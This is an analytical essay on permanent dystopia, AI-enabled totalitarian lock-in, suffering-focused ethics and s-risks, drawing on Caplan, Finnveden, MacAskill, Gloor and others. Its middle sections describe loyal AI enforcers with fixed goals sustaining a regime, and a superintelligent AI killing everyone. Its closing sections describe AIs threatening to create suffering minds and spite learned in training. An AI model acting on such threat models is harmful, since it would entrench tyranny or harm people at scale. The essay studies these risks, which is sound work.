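All of these governments had rivals, but a world government would have none. A commenter on a post by Caplan at Econlib (2005) suggested ancient Egypt as a better guide, since it kept a similar system for thousands of years with little outside pressure to change. However, a system can last much longer than any ruler's goals. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) mentions the pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to replace Egypt's many gods with one. The old religion gradually returned after his death.

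### Why totalitarian regimes ended

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky. The Nazis lost power only because they lost the war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life if he had been more cautious. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their governments were very secure even while millions of people starved.

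The Soviet Union and China changed because new leaders took power. Nikita Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave labourers and admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralized the party. Mikhail Gorbachev later lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union dissolved. In China, Deng Xiaoping let farming return to private hands and made Mao's ideology much less important in daily life. Caplan argues that both systems could have continued, but that their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to sustain them. On Econlib (2010), he guessed that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have killed a few million people and kept power.

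The new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from other countries, and its neighbours may eventually become strong enough to remove it with little risk to themselves. Totalitarian governments therefore had to choose between exposing future leaders to foreign ideas and falling behind their rivals.

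A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no better society to compare it with, and the government could let science and the economy stagnate without fear of invasion. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them would be nearly as stable, as long as they all stagnated together.

Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, but thinks it could later become totalitarian with no free country left to help. A commenter on Econlib replied that a carefully planned world government would give a would-be despot no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. That might make a totalitarian takeover less likely, but it would not help people recover from one.

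Caplan gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. The probability drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. These numbers imply at most a 20% chance that a single world state emerges, since a higher chance would push the total above 5%. Technology matters less in Caplan's estimates. Cheap genetic screening for personality would lower the risk to 3% if parents controlled it and raise it to 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

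Caplan's figure includes regimes that eventually fall, so it is not an estimate of permanent dystopia. A regime that lasted only a thousand years would count, although that is a millionth of a billion-year future.

### How AI could make a regime more durable

Caplan thought better surveillance would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was already enough to keep a country afraid. He saw secret sceptics inside the ruling party as the real threat. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove this threat by replacing the party.

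A ruler would first record the regime's goals in detail. Later readers of laws and holy books have to guess how to apply them to new situations. An AI that had spent years discussing hard cases with the founders could answer new questions as they would have, and copies of a founder's own mind, if they became possible, could do so even better.

The ruler would then have to prevent the record from decaying. Computers can do this by storing several copies of the data and using the version that most copies share. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of an error, the majority of three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. An earthquake could still destroy every copy in one building, so the regime would spread copies around the world and replace any it lost.

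The regime would also need loyal enforcers. Past rulers depended on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse orders or join a coup, but AI systems with the ruler's goals could do all these jobs. Giving AI systems those goals requires solving the alignment problem, but an easier version than AI companies face, because the enforcers need only be about as capable as people. A regime with no rivals could also take decades to test them and accept goals close but not identical to its own.

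The enforcers' goals might drift as they learned about a changing world. To catch this, the regime could restart the original AI and have it check the newer systems, as if American judges could ask the Constitution's framers what they meant. It could also reset its AIs often and have several of them vote on important decisions. As a last resort, it could ban philosophy and new technology so that its AIs never faced a question the regime's founders had not considered.

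Finally, the regime would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If it already controlled most of the world's economy and weapons, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons or rival institutions, or from escaping into space.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that such an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could avoid change altogether. Setting aside alien civilizations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are judging whether such stability is possible, not how likely it is to happen. They assume that the institution has the support of most of the world's economic and military powers, or has already overcome them.

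AI might also help rulers to live much longer, but this may not prolong most dictatorships by much. According to Finnveden and colleagues, an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators lose power before they die of old age. Indefinite life would make a bigger difference to a ruler like Stalin, whom nobody could remove.

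### From ten years of power to permanent power

A new regime would not need all these tools at once. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes rulers who can at first secure power for only ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A regime like this becomes less likely to collapse each year, so the formula $1/h$ no longer applies. If the yearly chance of collapse were constant and above zero, the regime would be certain to collapse eventually. But suppose it has a 10% chance of collapsing in its first ten years, a 5% chance in the next 20 if it survives those, 2.5% in the next 40, and so on. Its chance of never collapsing is then about 81%.

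Rulers might also change the people they rule. MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AIs whose preferences somebody chose, and that parents or governments may be able to choose children's preferences too. A dictator could fill the world with subjects who sincerely support the regime, so spying on them would be unnecessary. The most durable dystopia may therefore resemble the contented population in the earlier test cases more than the terror state, and its weight would then be closer to 0.

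MacAskill thinks that AGI is likely this century and that an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, could leave one country or alliance far stronger than the rest. Its leaders would want to keep their power, and would have more to gain from keeping it if they could live indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate covers good outcomes becoming permanent as well as bad ones, so it isn't the chance of dystopia.

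### How likely is it?

80,000 Hours multiplies three rough estimates for the next century:

- a 25% chance that technology makes it possible to entrench a regime indefinitely
- a 25% chance that, if so, somebody tries
- a 5% chance that an attempt succeeds

The result is about 0.3%, or 1 in 330. Spread evenly over a thousand years, Caplan's 5% would be about 0.5% a century, which is surprisingly close to that figure given how different the methods are. But Caplan expects world government to emerge gradually over centuries, while 80,000 Hours expects AI to create most of the danger.

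The total depends heavily on the assumptions. MacAskill cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2100. If AGI were enough to make entrenchment possible, replacing the first 25% with 90% would raise the total to about 1.1%. Also raising the chance of success to 20% would bring it to 4.5%.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of success so low partly because it expects other countries to resist. The researcher David Althaus doubts this, since autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did before and during the Second World War. Autocracies control perhaps 20–25% of the world economy, and if defence is easier than attack, they could hold a similar share of the future without conquering anyone. Althaus thinks one totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control most of the future, but he sees perhaps more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian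 or fanatical regime will control a significant part of it and cause vast suffering there.

### What could still bring it down

*Drifting values.* Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out every cause of drift. An AI might not store its goals separately from its other knowledge, so learning something new could change them. Honest moral reflection might also lead very different regimes to similar conclusions, in which case bad values would last only in regimes that prevented reflection. If a regime banned new ideas and so stopped developing technology too early, it could not leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. That is billions of years away, so the dystopia could still last a very long time.

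*Rivalry inside the ruling group.* Military regimes are the most fragile autocracies in the Geddes data, and their leaders lose power at a rate of about 16–20% a year. A small group that shared control of an AI could be fragile too, because each member would have reason to fear that another was secretly changing the AI's loyalties. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people with different goals could design an AI to enforce a compromise. This would work only if they could all verify what the AI would do. A single dictator with loyal AIs would face fewer rivals.

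*Technical failure.* Voting among copies of an AI corrects random errors but not a flaw that all the copies share. If such a flaw made the AI enforcers disloyal, they would probably rule in the regime's place instead of restoring freedom, so the regime's collapse might not end the dystopia.

It would also be hard to know that a regime's yearly chance of collapse was tiny. A century without a collapse would be strong evidence only against yearly risks above about 3%, because a regime with a 3% risk would have roughly a 5% chance of lasting that long. Simulations could provide more evidence, but not about dangers nobody had thought to simulate.

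*A change of mind.* MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might reflect and give up power, though he thinks dictators are less likely than other people to hear opposing arguments. If an immortal ruler had even a 0.1% chance of doing this each year, the regime would last only a thousand years on average. The ruler could prevent such a change of mind by handing power to an AI with fixed goals, or by altering their own mind so that no argument could move them. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that most people may not want to create an institution they could never change.

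These objections make an endless dystopia less likely, but most of them do not apply to every regime. If one regime in ten could avoid them all, a new world tyranny would still have a 10% chance of being permanent.

### Two hundred years or forever

On the total view, a dystopia that lasted 200 years and was followed by a full recovery would be about one five-millionth as bad as one that lasted a billion years. If people settled space afterwards, they would lose only about 0.00002% of the future to the delay, assuming, as Bostrom does, that the stars stay usable for a billion years.

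The people who lived through it would still suffer a great deal. The mildly miserable regime described earlier would take 400 years to do as much harm as extinction would do to people now alive, so in 200 years it would do half as much. For people alive today, an endless dystopia might be no worse than a 200-year one, since without longer lifespans none of them would outlive either. A person-affecting view that counts only their interests therefore gives the two almost the same weight.

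Recovery is also uncertain. If the regime fell in a war that had a 50% chance of causing extinction, a 200-year dystopia would be worth only about 0.5 on the total view.

The choice between concentration and diffusion can depend on how long a dystopia is likely to last. Suppose that the chances of dystopia in the earlier example, 20% under concentration and 5% under diffusion, include regimes that eventually fall. Let a dystopia that ends be worth 0.8 and a permanent one −0.5. If a fraction $p$ of dystopias are permanent, a dystopia is worth $0.8 - 1.3p$ on average. With disorder worth 0.8, concentration is better if that average is above 0.4, so $p$ must be below about 31%. Someone who thinks a permanent dystopia is worse than extinction could therefore still choose concentration if they expect most tyrannies to fall.

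But concentration probably makes dystopias more durable as well as more likely, because it removes the outside rivals that helped end past regimes. If half of dystopias were permanent under concentration but only a tenth were under diffusion, the average weight of a dystopia would be 0.15 under concentration and 0.67 under diffusion. Diffusion would then be better by about 0.06.

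## Moral views on which vast suffering is worse than extinction

The calculations so far have mostly counted a unit of misery as heavily as a unit of happiness. Suffering-focused views give misery more weight, and some hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst misery. Someone with such a view might therefore prefer extinction to many futures that nobody would call dystopian, including mostly happy ones in which enough people suffered.

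### The main views

Negative utilitarians think the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord traces the idea to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. Popper meant this as a rule of thumb for governments, not a complete morality. The philosopher R. N. Smart named the view while attacking it.

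Ord separates four versions, which this table compares with classical utilitarianism.

| View | Can happiness make up for a pinprick? | Can it make up for the agony of a million people? | Is a happy world without suffering better than an empty one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute (or strong) | No | No | No, they are equally good |
| Lexical | No | No | Yes |
| Lexical threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak | Yes | Yes, but it takes far more happiness | Yes |
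| Classical utilitarianism | Yes | Yes, with an equal amount | Yes |

Lexical negative utilitarians rank outcomes by how much suffering they contain and use happiness only to break ties. Threshold views give suffering this priority only above a certain level.

Other theories give reasons why happiness might not compensate for suffering. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all, a view he calls antifrustrationism. If we make someone thirsty and then give them a drink, the world is no better than before, and if we withhold the drink, it is worse. By the same reasoning, adding a person whose every wish comes true makes the world no better, and adding a person with one frustrated wish makes it slightly worse.

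*Tranquilism* (Gloor 2017, Center on Long-Term Risk) applies a similar idea to experiences. It defines a moment as being as good as it can be for someone if and only if they have no craving to change it. Someone dozing contentedly in a chair is then doing as well as someone in ecstasy. The idea comes from Buddhism. Tranquilism is only a theory of which experiences are good, so a tranquilist can also value knowledge or keeping promises. It also covers less than antifrustrationism. If a novelist wants readers to remember her and they forget her after she dies, that is bad according to antifrustrationism but not according to tranquilism, because she never feels it.

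The procreation asymmetry, which McMahan named, is narrower still because it applies only to creating people. Someone who accepts it might agree that happiness outweighs suffering in the lives of people who already exist.

### The same order, different gaps

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, groups these views by what they recommend in practice. A view is downside-focused if, given the facts, its holders should mainly try to make bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if they should mainly try to bring about very good ones. Gloor compares four futures of equal length:

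- *Business as usual.* Life on Earth continues as it is now, with poverty, disease and factory farms, and nobody settles space.
- *Astronomical suffering.* A civilization spreads through space and is miserable. About 90% of its members suffer moderately, the other 10% suffer severely or unbearably, and there is little or no happiness.
- *Small paradise.* Suffering ends and everyone on Earth is happier than anyone can be today.
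- *Astronomical paradise.* The same happiness spreads across as many galaxies as possible.

To see how the views differ, suppose business as usual contains 1 unit of happiness and 1 of suffering. Small paradise contains 5 units of happiness, astronomical paradise contains 5,000, and astronomical suffering contains 1,000 units of suffering. These numbers are invented. The table shows how much value each improvement adds under each view.

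| Improvement | Classical utilitarian | Weak negative utilitarian who counts suffering 100 times | Absolute negative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering to business as usual | 1,000 | 99,901 | 999 |
| Business as usual to small paradise | 5 | 104 | 1 |
| Small paradise to astronomical paradise | 4,995 | 4,995 | 0 |

All three rank astronomical suffering last, and none ranks astronomical paradise below small paradise. But the classical utilitarian gains most from reaching astronomical paradise, while the other two gain most from avoiding astronomical suffering. With these numbers, anyone who counts suffering more than about five times as heavily as happiness gains more from avoiding the worst future than from turning business as usual into the best one.

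The differences in value between outcomes determine what people should work on. Gloor imagines a 10% chance of business as usual and a 10% chance of astronomical suffering. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise. Another would shift one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual. An absolute negative utilitarian would value the paradise project at 0.1 × 1, or 0.1, and the other at 0.01 × 999, or about 10. If the paradise were astronomical in scale, a classical utilitarian would value the paradise project at 500 and the other at only 10.

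Gloor thinks a view clearly counts as downside-focused if preventing extreme suffering matters at least 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as much as creating the best happiness. At lower ratios, whether a view is downside-focused depends on which futures are likely. Gloor guesses that a realistic astronomical paradise, with a little suffering in it, is about 40 times less likely than the many settled futures that contain far less happiness. Futures as bad as astronomical suffering are also very rare, because most futures would mix happiness with misery. Gloor would become more hopeful if, for example, many countries banned factory farming within a few decades, especially for moral reasons.

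The weak negative utilitarian in the table can still use the 0-to-1 scale, on which extinction is worth 0 and astronomical paradise is worth 1. Astronomical suffering is then worth −20, so this person should prefer extinction to any gamble between paradise and suffering in which the chance of suffering is above about 5%. For the classical utilitarian, astronomical suffering is worth −0.2, and extinction is better only if the chance of suffering is above about 83%.

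The scale does not work for absolute negative utilitarians, who value a painless paradise exactly as much as an empty universe. They could instead score an empty universe 0 and astronomical suffering −1, which puts business as usual at −0.001 and both paradises at 0. The chances of extinction and of a good future would then hardly affect their choice between concentrating AI power and spreading it. They would only need to know which arrangement makes vast suffering more likely.

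### A paradise in which 1% suffer

Gloor also considers a paradise in which 99% of people are very happy and 1% are in constant misery. To add this case to the example, suppose each miserable person suffers as intensely as each happy person flourishes, which gives 4,950 units of happiness and 50 of suffering.

The classical utilitarian values this future at 4,900, close to the value of a perfect paradise. The weak negative utilitarian values it at 4,950 − 5,000, or −50, which is about the same as business as usual and slightly worse than extinction. Someone who counted suffering 1,000 times as heavily as happiness would value it at about −45,000. Because this future has 99 happy people for each miserable one, it is worse than extinction for anyone who counts suffering more than 99 times as heavily as happiness.

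If a trillion people lived in this paradise, ten billion would be in misery, more than the number of people alive today. Many people who are not negative utilitarians would hesitate to create such a world. Gloor compares this intuition to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, and which some citizens leave. But most people who share the intuition would want to rescue the child rather than destroy the city. Almost every moral view favours curing whatever makes the 1% miserable, and very few favour preventing their suffering by preventing everyone else's happiness too.

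### Ord's objections

Ord has a separate objection to each version of negative utilitarianism. Against the absolute version, he imagines a utopia that is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its people with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. Absolute negative utilitarianism implies that this loss would not matter. The lexical version implies that we should impose the loss on everyone to spare one person a prick from a rose thorn, even if that person thinks the smell of the rose was worth it.

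His continuity objection to threshold views starts with a series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each is only finitely worse than the next, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. Enough happiness can make up for a pinprick, so a larger amount must be able to make up for agony. To avoid this conclusion, defenders of a threshold must accept a sudden jump somewhere, such as a barely noticeable increase in pain that makes things infinitely worse.

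The argument leaves open how much happiness it would take to outweigh agony. If there were 100 steps and each pain were 10% worse than the next, agony would be about 14,000 times as bad as a pinprick. If each were twice as bad, it would be about $10^{30}$ times as bad. Someone who accepts a ratio that large has given up the threshold but may still make the same choices in practice as someone who keeps it.

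Weak negative utilitarians need a unit for comparing happiness and suffering. If a unit of each is defined as equally important morally, a unit of suffering cannot matter more than a unit of happiness. Ord thinks the only workable unit is how much an experience adds to or takes away from a person's wellbeing. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 such units of suffering in exchange for 10 of happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much, the trade is worth 10 − 50 = −40, so weak negative utilitarians should prevent it even though it would be better for everybody.

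Popper's remark that one man's pain cannot be outweighed by another man's pleasure suggests a way around this. We could weigh happiness and suffering equally within each life, as the person living it might, and give extra weight only to lives that are bad on balance. Everyone could then make the trade, and the miserable 1% in the flawed paradise would still count heavily.

*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) rejects the assumption that happiness is good in itself. Knutsson cannot recall any experience that felt better than neutral, and reports that even major accomplishments mostly brought relief. If nobody feels better than neutral, a utopia would have no positive happiness to lose. Most people would describe their lives differently. Knutsson thinks the disagreement is partly about what to call an experience, and doubts that further argument could settle it.

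Ord also argues that if most lives are bad on balance, negative utilitarians should think it would be good, other things being equal, for their own mothers to die. An antifrustrationist could reply that death frustrates a person's wish to go on living. Absolute negative utilitarians cannot give this reply, because they count only suffering, and the dead do not suffer.

Ord's claim that no mainstream philosopher has supported negative utilitarianism is too strong. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* quotes several philosophers who have supported it or something close to it, including J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian". Knutsson (2016) also objects that Ord makes strong claims without mentioning published work that challenges them.

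### Why preventing extinction might not be a priority

Gloor concludes that preventing human extinction is not a priority on downside-focused views, and that some ways of preventing it could do harm. Gloor distinguishes two kinds of s-risk. In an s-risk by action, people or their descendants create vast suffering that would not otherwise exist, for instance by settling space with minds that suffer. In an s-risk by omission, they fail to relieve vast suffering that exists elsewhere.

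Extinction would remove nearly all s-risks by action, because an extinct species cannot settle space. Some s-risks by omission might remain, but Gloor thinks they are less likely because the universe appears to be empty. Humanity could relieve such suffering only if people with compassionate values firmly controlled the future. Downside-focused people therefore seem to have more to lose than gain from space settlement.

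People need not be negative utilitarians to rank some futures below extinction. As Gloor points out, many people with upside-focused views would agree that a future in which most lives are hellish is worse than no future. They disagree with downside-focused people about how much suffering, or risk of suffering, is worth accepting for a good future.

The argument does not apply if AI causes the extinction. A superintelligent AI that killed everyone would probably settle space to pursue its own goals, and it might create suffering minds whenever they were useful. Gloor therefore thinks work on AI alignment is probably good on downside-focused views too. But that work could backfire, because an AI with almost the right values might cause more suffering than one indifferent to people.

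Whether preventing an engineered pandemic or nuclear war would reduce the risk of vast suffering depends on what would happen after the catastrophe. Gloor guesses that a large catastrophe of this kind would have an 80–93% chance of delaying space settlement rather than preventing it. If the chance is 85%, preventing the catastrophe reduces the risk only if a rebuilt civilization would be more than 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as likely as ours to cause vast suffering. Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilization would probably be worse than ours, but tentatively doubts that the difference would be that large.

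### The case that preventing extinction is good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, though extrapolating from today's world did not give them a clear answer. In their model, a future in which humanity spread people and animals through space was good overall if they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but bad overall if they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

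Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely largely on what future people will want. They expect some to want the things we would value after careful reflection and others to want things we are neutral about, but very few to want exactly what we abhor. Powerful people who shape the future on purpose are therefore likely, in their view, to create far more value than disvalue. They admit that side effects could be terrible, as with factory farms, which people built because they wanted meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer. Even so, they think space settlement has positive expected value unless one's view is strongly focused on disvalue.

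They also give reasons to prevent extinction that could persuade people with such views. If humans died out, another species or an alien civilization might settle space instead and care even less about suffering. Much of the work to prevent extinction also encourages countries to cooperate and prevents smaller catastrophes, which could leave survivors with worse values.

Humanity might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20% chance that the universe already contains things we would care about, and that if it does, altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on reducing the disvalue among them. They also guess that future people will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on cruel ones. On these guesses, cruelty would take about 2.5% of the resources spent on the two kinds of aim, and rescue would take an average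 of about 5% (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.975), so humanity would prevent about twice as much suffering as it caused.

A suffering-focused critic can challenge the 40-to-1 ratio. If it were 10 to 1, 10% of the resources would go to cruelty and only 4.5% to rescue. The two shares would be equal at 21 to 1. The estimate also leaves out the suffering that people would create as a side effect, although side effects cause most of the suffering on farms today. Even altruists might add to it, for example by filling empty planets with wildlife, which would include hungry and diseased animals.

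Another argument is that survival keeps our options open, because wiser descendants could decide not to settle space if they concluded it would be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this helps only a little, and illustrate why with made-up numbers. Suppose a disvalue-focused view and a balanced view are equally likely to be right, and good and indifferent people are equally likely to control the future.

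| Who controls the future | Value on the disvalue-focused view | Value on the balanced view |
|---|---|---|
| Good people | −10, or 0 if they choose not to settle space | 100 |
| Indifferent people | −100 | −5 |

The average is −3.75 if everyone settles space and −1.25 if good people can decide against it. The worst case is still −100 because indifferent people would settle space anyway. Gloor makes the same criticism, although both sources think the option of changing course has some value.

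Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that, from the most sceptical suffering-focused view, specific efforts to prevent extinction look roughly neutral. Gloor calls such work unpromising and possibly harmful. They disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest, and both think work to prevent extinction by AI is probably good.

Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) gives an argument that doesn't depend on utilitarianism. It is reasonable to drive a badly injured person to hospital faster than usual, even though this slightly increases the risk to pedestrians, but it would be wrong to take the same risk just to give someone more pleasure. Knutsson calls something a pure benefit if it doesn't reduce anything bad, and thinks that happy lives for people who would not otherwise exist may be pure benefits. If so, we should not expose others to a risk of extreme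 suffering to create such lives. Knutsson concludes that efforts to prevent extinction should generally also reduce the risk of vast suffering, or at least not increase it.

But preventing extinction is not a pure benefit, because it would also prevent the deaths of everyone alive. Someone could accept Knutsson's principle and still think saving those people justifies some risk to future people. The principle is a stronger reason against settling space, since people could choose not to do so without anyone dying.

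### The world-destruction objection

If the best way to minimize suffering is for nobody to exist, it seems a negative utilitarian should kill everyone painlessly if they could. According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection to his own similar theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart published it in English in 1958. Ord reports that Popper accepted that this would follow if minimizing suffering were the test of right action, but said he had never meant it as such a test.

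Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. A traditional utilitarian should approve of killing everyone in a paradise and replacing them with new beings whose total wellbeing would be slightly greater. Knutsson finds this even harder to accept, because killing to prevent something worse, as when police shoot an attacker, seems easier to justify than killing to create more happiness.

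Defenders of either theory can say that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. If only humans died out, nobody would be left to help wild animals. If all life on Earth ended, creatures that suffer could evolve again, or aliens could settle space instead. On the other side, Knutsson mentions that extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering through space. He does not try to settle which theory is more likely to recommend killing everyone in practice, but thinks it is not obviously negative utilitarianism.

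Some utilitarians say that good people should develop firm dispositions against killing instead of calculating each time. Knutsson rejects this defence for both theories, because an act can be right by utilitarian standards even if a person with the best dispositions would refuse to do it.

Knutsson's reply works against someone who rejects negative utilitarianism in favour of traditional utilitarianism, but not against someone who thinks killing everyone is wrong whatever it achieves, since that person can reject both theories. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry 2023) instead changes the theory of value. It proposes a negative utilitarianism based on needs rather than pleasure and pain, which is meant to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

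### Why proponents reject violence

Gloor holds that downside-focused people should not increase the risk of extinction. An attempt to cause extinction could easily fail and leave survivors with worse values and more conflict, which might lead to more suffering later. Knutsson adds that people with unusual values have strong reasons to compromise, because they need others to cooperate with them on what matters most. A more speculative argument from decision theory is that if you would kill everyone for the sake of your values, you should expect similar agents elsewhere in the universe to do the same for theirs.

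These practical reasons could fail if someone were certain of success, but Gloor also gives a moral one. Morality involves both caring about others and respecting what they want to do with their lives, and most people want humanity to continue. Someone could therefore give priority to reducing suffering and still think it wrong to cause extinction, even if extinction would reduce suffering.

Gloor recommends that people with different moral views look for projects they can all support. These include preventing an AI arms race, improving cooperation between countries, encouraging concern for animals and digital minds, and designing AI so that its failures do not lead to the worst outcomes. Suppose preventing pandemics is worth 100 to upside-focused people and −5 to downside-focused people, while preventing the worst AI failures is worth 10 to the first group and 50 to the second. If both groups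 support both projects, upside-focused people gain 110 and downside-focused people gain 45. Downside-focused people do much better this way than if they obstruct pandemic prevention and lose the other group's help. People who are unsure which view is right have a further reason to favour such projects.

The practical case for compromise is strongest when no group can get its way alone. A ruler with secure control of the most powerful AI would not need anyone's cooperation. If that ruler believed in minimizing suffering above all else, only moral reasons like Gloor's would keep them from ending humanity.

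## Whether concentrated or spread-out power makes vast suffering likelier

Spreading power out might make vast suffering less likely, because no single tyrant could then inflict it across the universe. But many powerful actors could threaten one another with atrocities, or get ahead by exploiting minds that suffer, and a single authority could prevent both.

### Cruel and fanatical rulers

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about rulers with strong "dark" traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends). Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had a film made of the hanging of men who had plotted to kill him, and one of his ministers recalled him watching it over and over. If a sadist controlled the world through loyal AI, nobody could restrain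 them.

Atrocities have occurred under such leaders, but that does not show how much their personalities mattered. Political instability or extremist ideology may have mattered more, and historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge both problems but reply that some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, governed fairly well, so character plausibly makes a difference.

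A ruler could also cause vast suffering out of conviction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. It attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors, and less than 3% to democracies. Many of these classifications are uncertain. One commenter objected that confidence in mainstream ideologies also leads to mass killing, citing the 500,000 to 1 million people killed in Indonesia in 1965–66 with Western encouragement.

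Fanatics are a problem for Habryka's argument that rulers become kinder once they are secure, because a ruler who thinks evil people deserve endless pain would have no reason to become kinder after winning.

Such beliefs may not be rare. The same work reports a survey of 1,084 people, after exclusions, in six countries. Between 11% and 14% of participants in each of the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did. These percentages include only people who also said, in separate questions, that the punishment should last forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. But the samples were not representative, many people answered inconsistently, and agreeing with an abstract statement is very different from building a hell.

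Spreading power out would not remove cruel actors. Suppose 5% of people would devote whatever they controlled to making others suffer. If one randomly chosen person ruled the universe, there would be a 5% chance that all of it was devoted to suffering. If a hundred random people each ruled an equal part, about five of them would do this, so about 5% of the universe would be. The expected suffering is the same, although someone who especially fears the worst case should prefer to spread power out.

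Spreading power out leads to less suffering on average if sole rulers tend to be crueller than other people, as Davidson expects of those who seize power. It also does so if neighbours can restrain cruel regimes, but they may not try. North Korea's economy is worth only about $30 billion, yet its nuclear weapons help deter outsiders from stopping its abuses.

### Minds that nobody protects

Vast suffering could arise without anyone wanting it. As Gloor explains in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, an AI with an ambitious goal might build huge numbers of smaller programs to work as robot overseers or scientists, and might run detailed simulations of evolution for research. Some of these programs might be able to suffer. If the AI did not care about their suffering, it would accept it for even a slight gain in efficiency. Nobody knows whether digital minds can suffer,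 but Gloor thinks even a 5% chance would matter a great deal, because there could be so many of them.

If power is concentrated, the main danger is that the authority fixes its values too early. For example, it might adopt a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds, and nobody could later correct the mistake. Because humans might still live well in such futures, Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* separates them from totalitarian ones and calls them "non-anthropocentric disasters". Martin gives them question marks instead of ratings for likelihood and severity, since both depend partly on philosophical assumptions.

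A compassionate authority, however, could protect digital minds everywhere. Gloor suggests that an AI concerned about suffering would run fewer or less detailed simulations and use robots that were slightly less efficient but happy most of the time.

Competition puts states that treat digital workers well at a disadvantage. Suppose two rival states are the same size, but one grows 2 percentage points more slowly each year because it treats its digital workers well. After a century, the other state would be about seven times as large. A treaty could remove this disadvantage, but only if the states could verify compliance. Gloor also suspects that AI systems with many rivals would create more minds capable of suffering, because predicting opponents and reacting quickly may require abilities that go with sentience.

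Spreading power out lets some groups protect digital minds even when others refuse, and persuade others by example. This is an advantage over a single authority that has locked in the wrong values, but it helps only if the groups that care about digital minds are not driven out by those that don't.

### Threats between powerful AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers deliberately caused suffering to be among the largest s-risks in expectation. According to Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, the center worries most about suffering created during conflict between advanced AI systems. An AI could threaten to create millions of minds in agony unless a rival that cares about people gives way. Besieging armies have similarly promised to spare civilians from torture if a city surrendered.

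It is not obvious why highly intelligent systems would ever carry out such threats, since both sides would usually do better with a deal. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives several reasons:

- *Private information.* Each side may be unsure how strong the other is or how willing it is to fight, and may gamble that it will give in.
- *Promises that nobody can enforce.* A declining power may attack a rising one because it cannot trust the other to honour a deal later.
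- *Incompatible commitments.* Both sides may bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met.

Spite would make each of these worse, because a spiteful side counts the other's losses as gains. Clifton warns that training could encourage spite if it rewarded AI systems for outperforming their opponents, since harming an opponent would then increase a system's reward.

### A threat that hurts both sides

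DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. For illustration, suppose the resource is worth 100 to each AI. If both negotiate, they split it equally. If only one locks in its demand, the other accepts 40. If both lock in, there is no deal, and each carries out its threat. Each AI loses 10 by carrying out its own threat and 50 from the other's, so both end up with −60.

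| | B negotiates | B locks in a demand for 60% |
|---|---|---|
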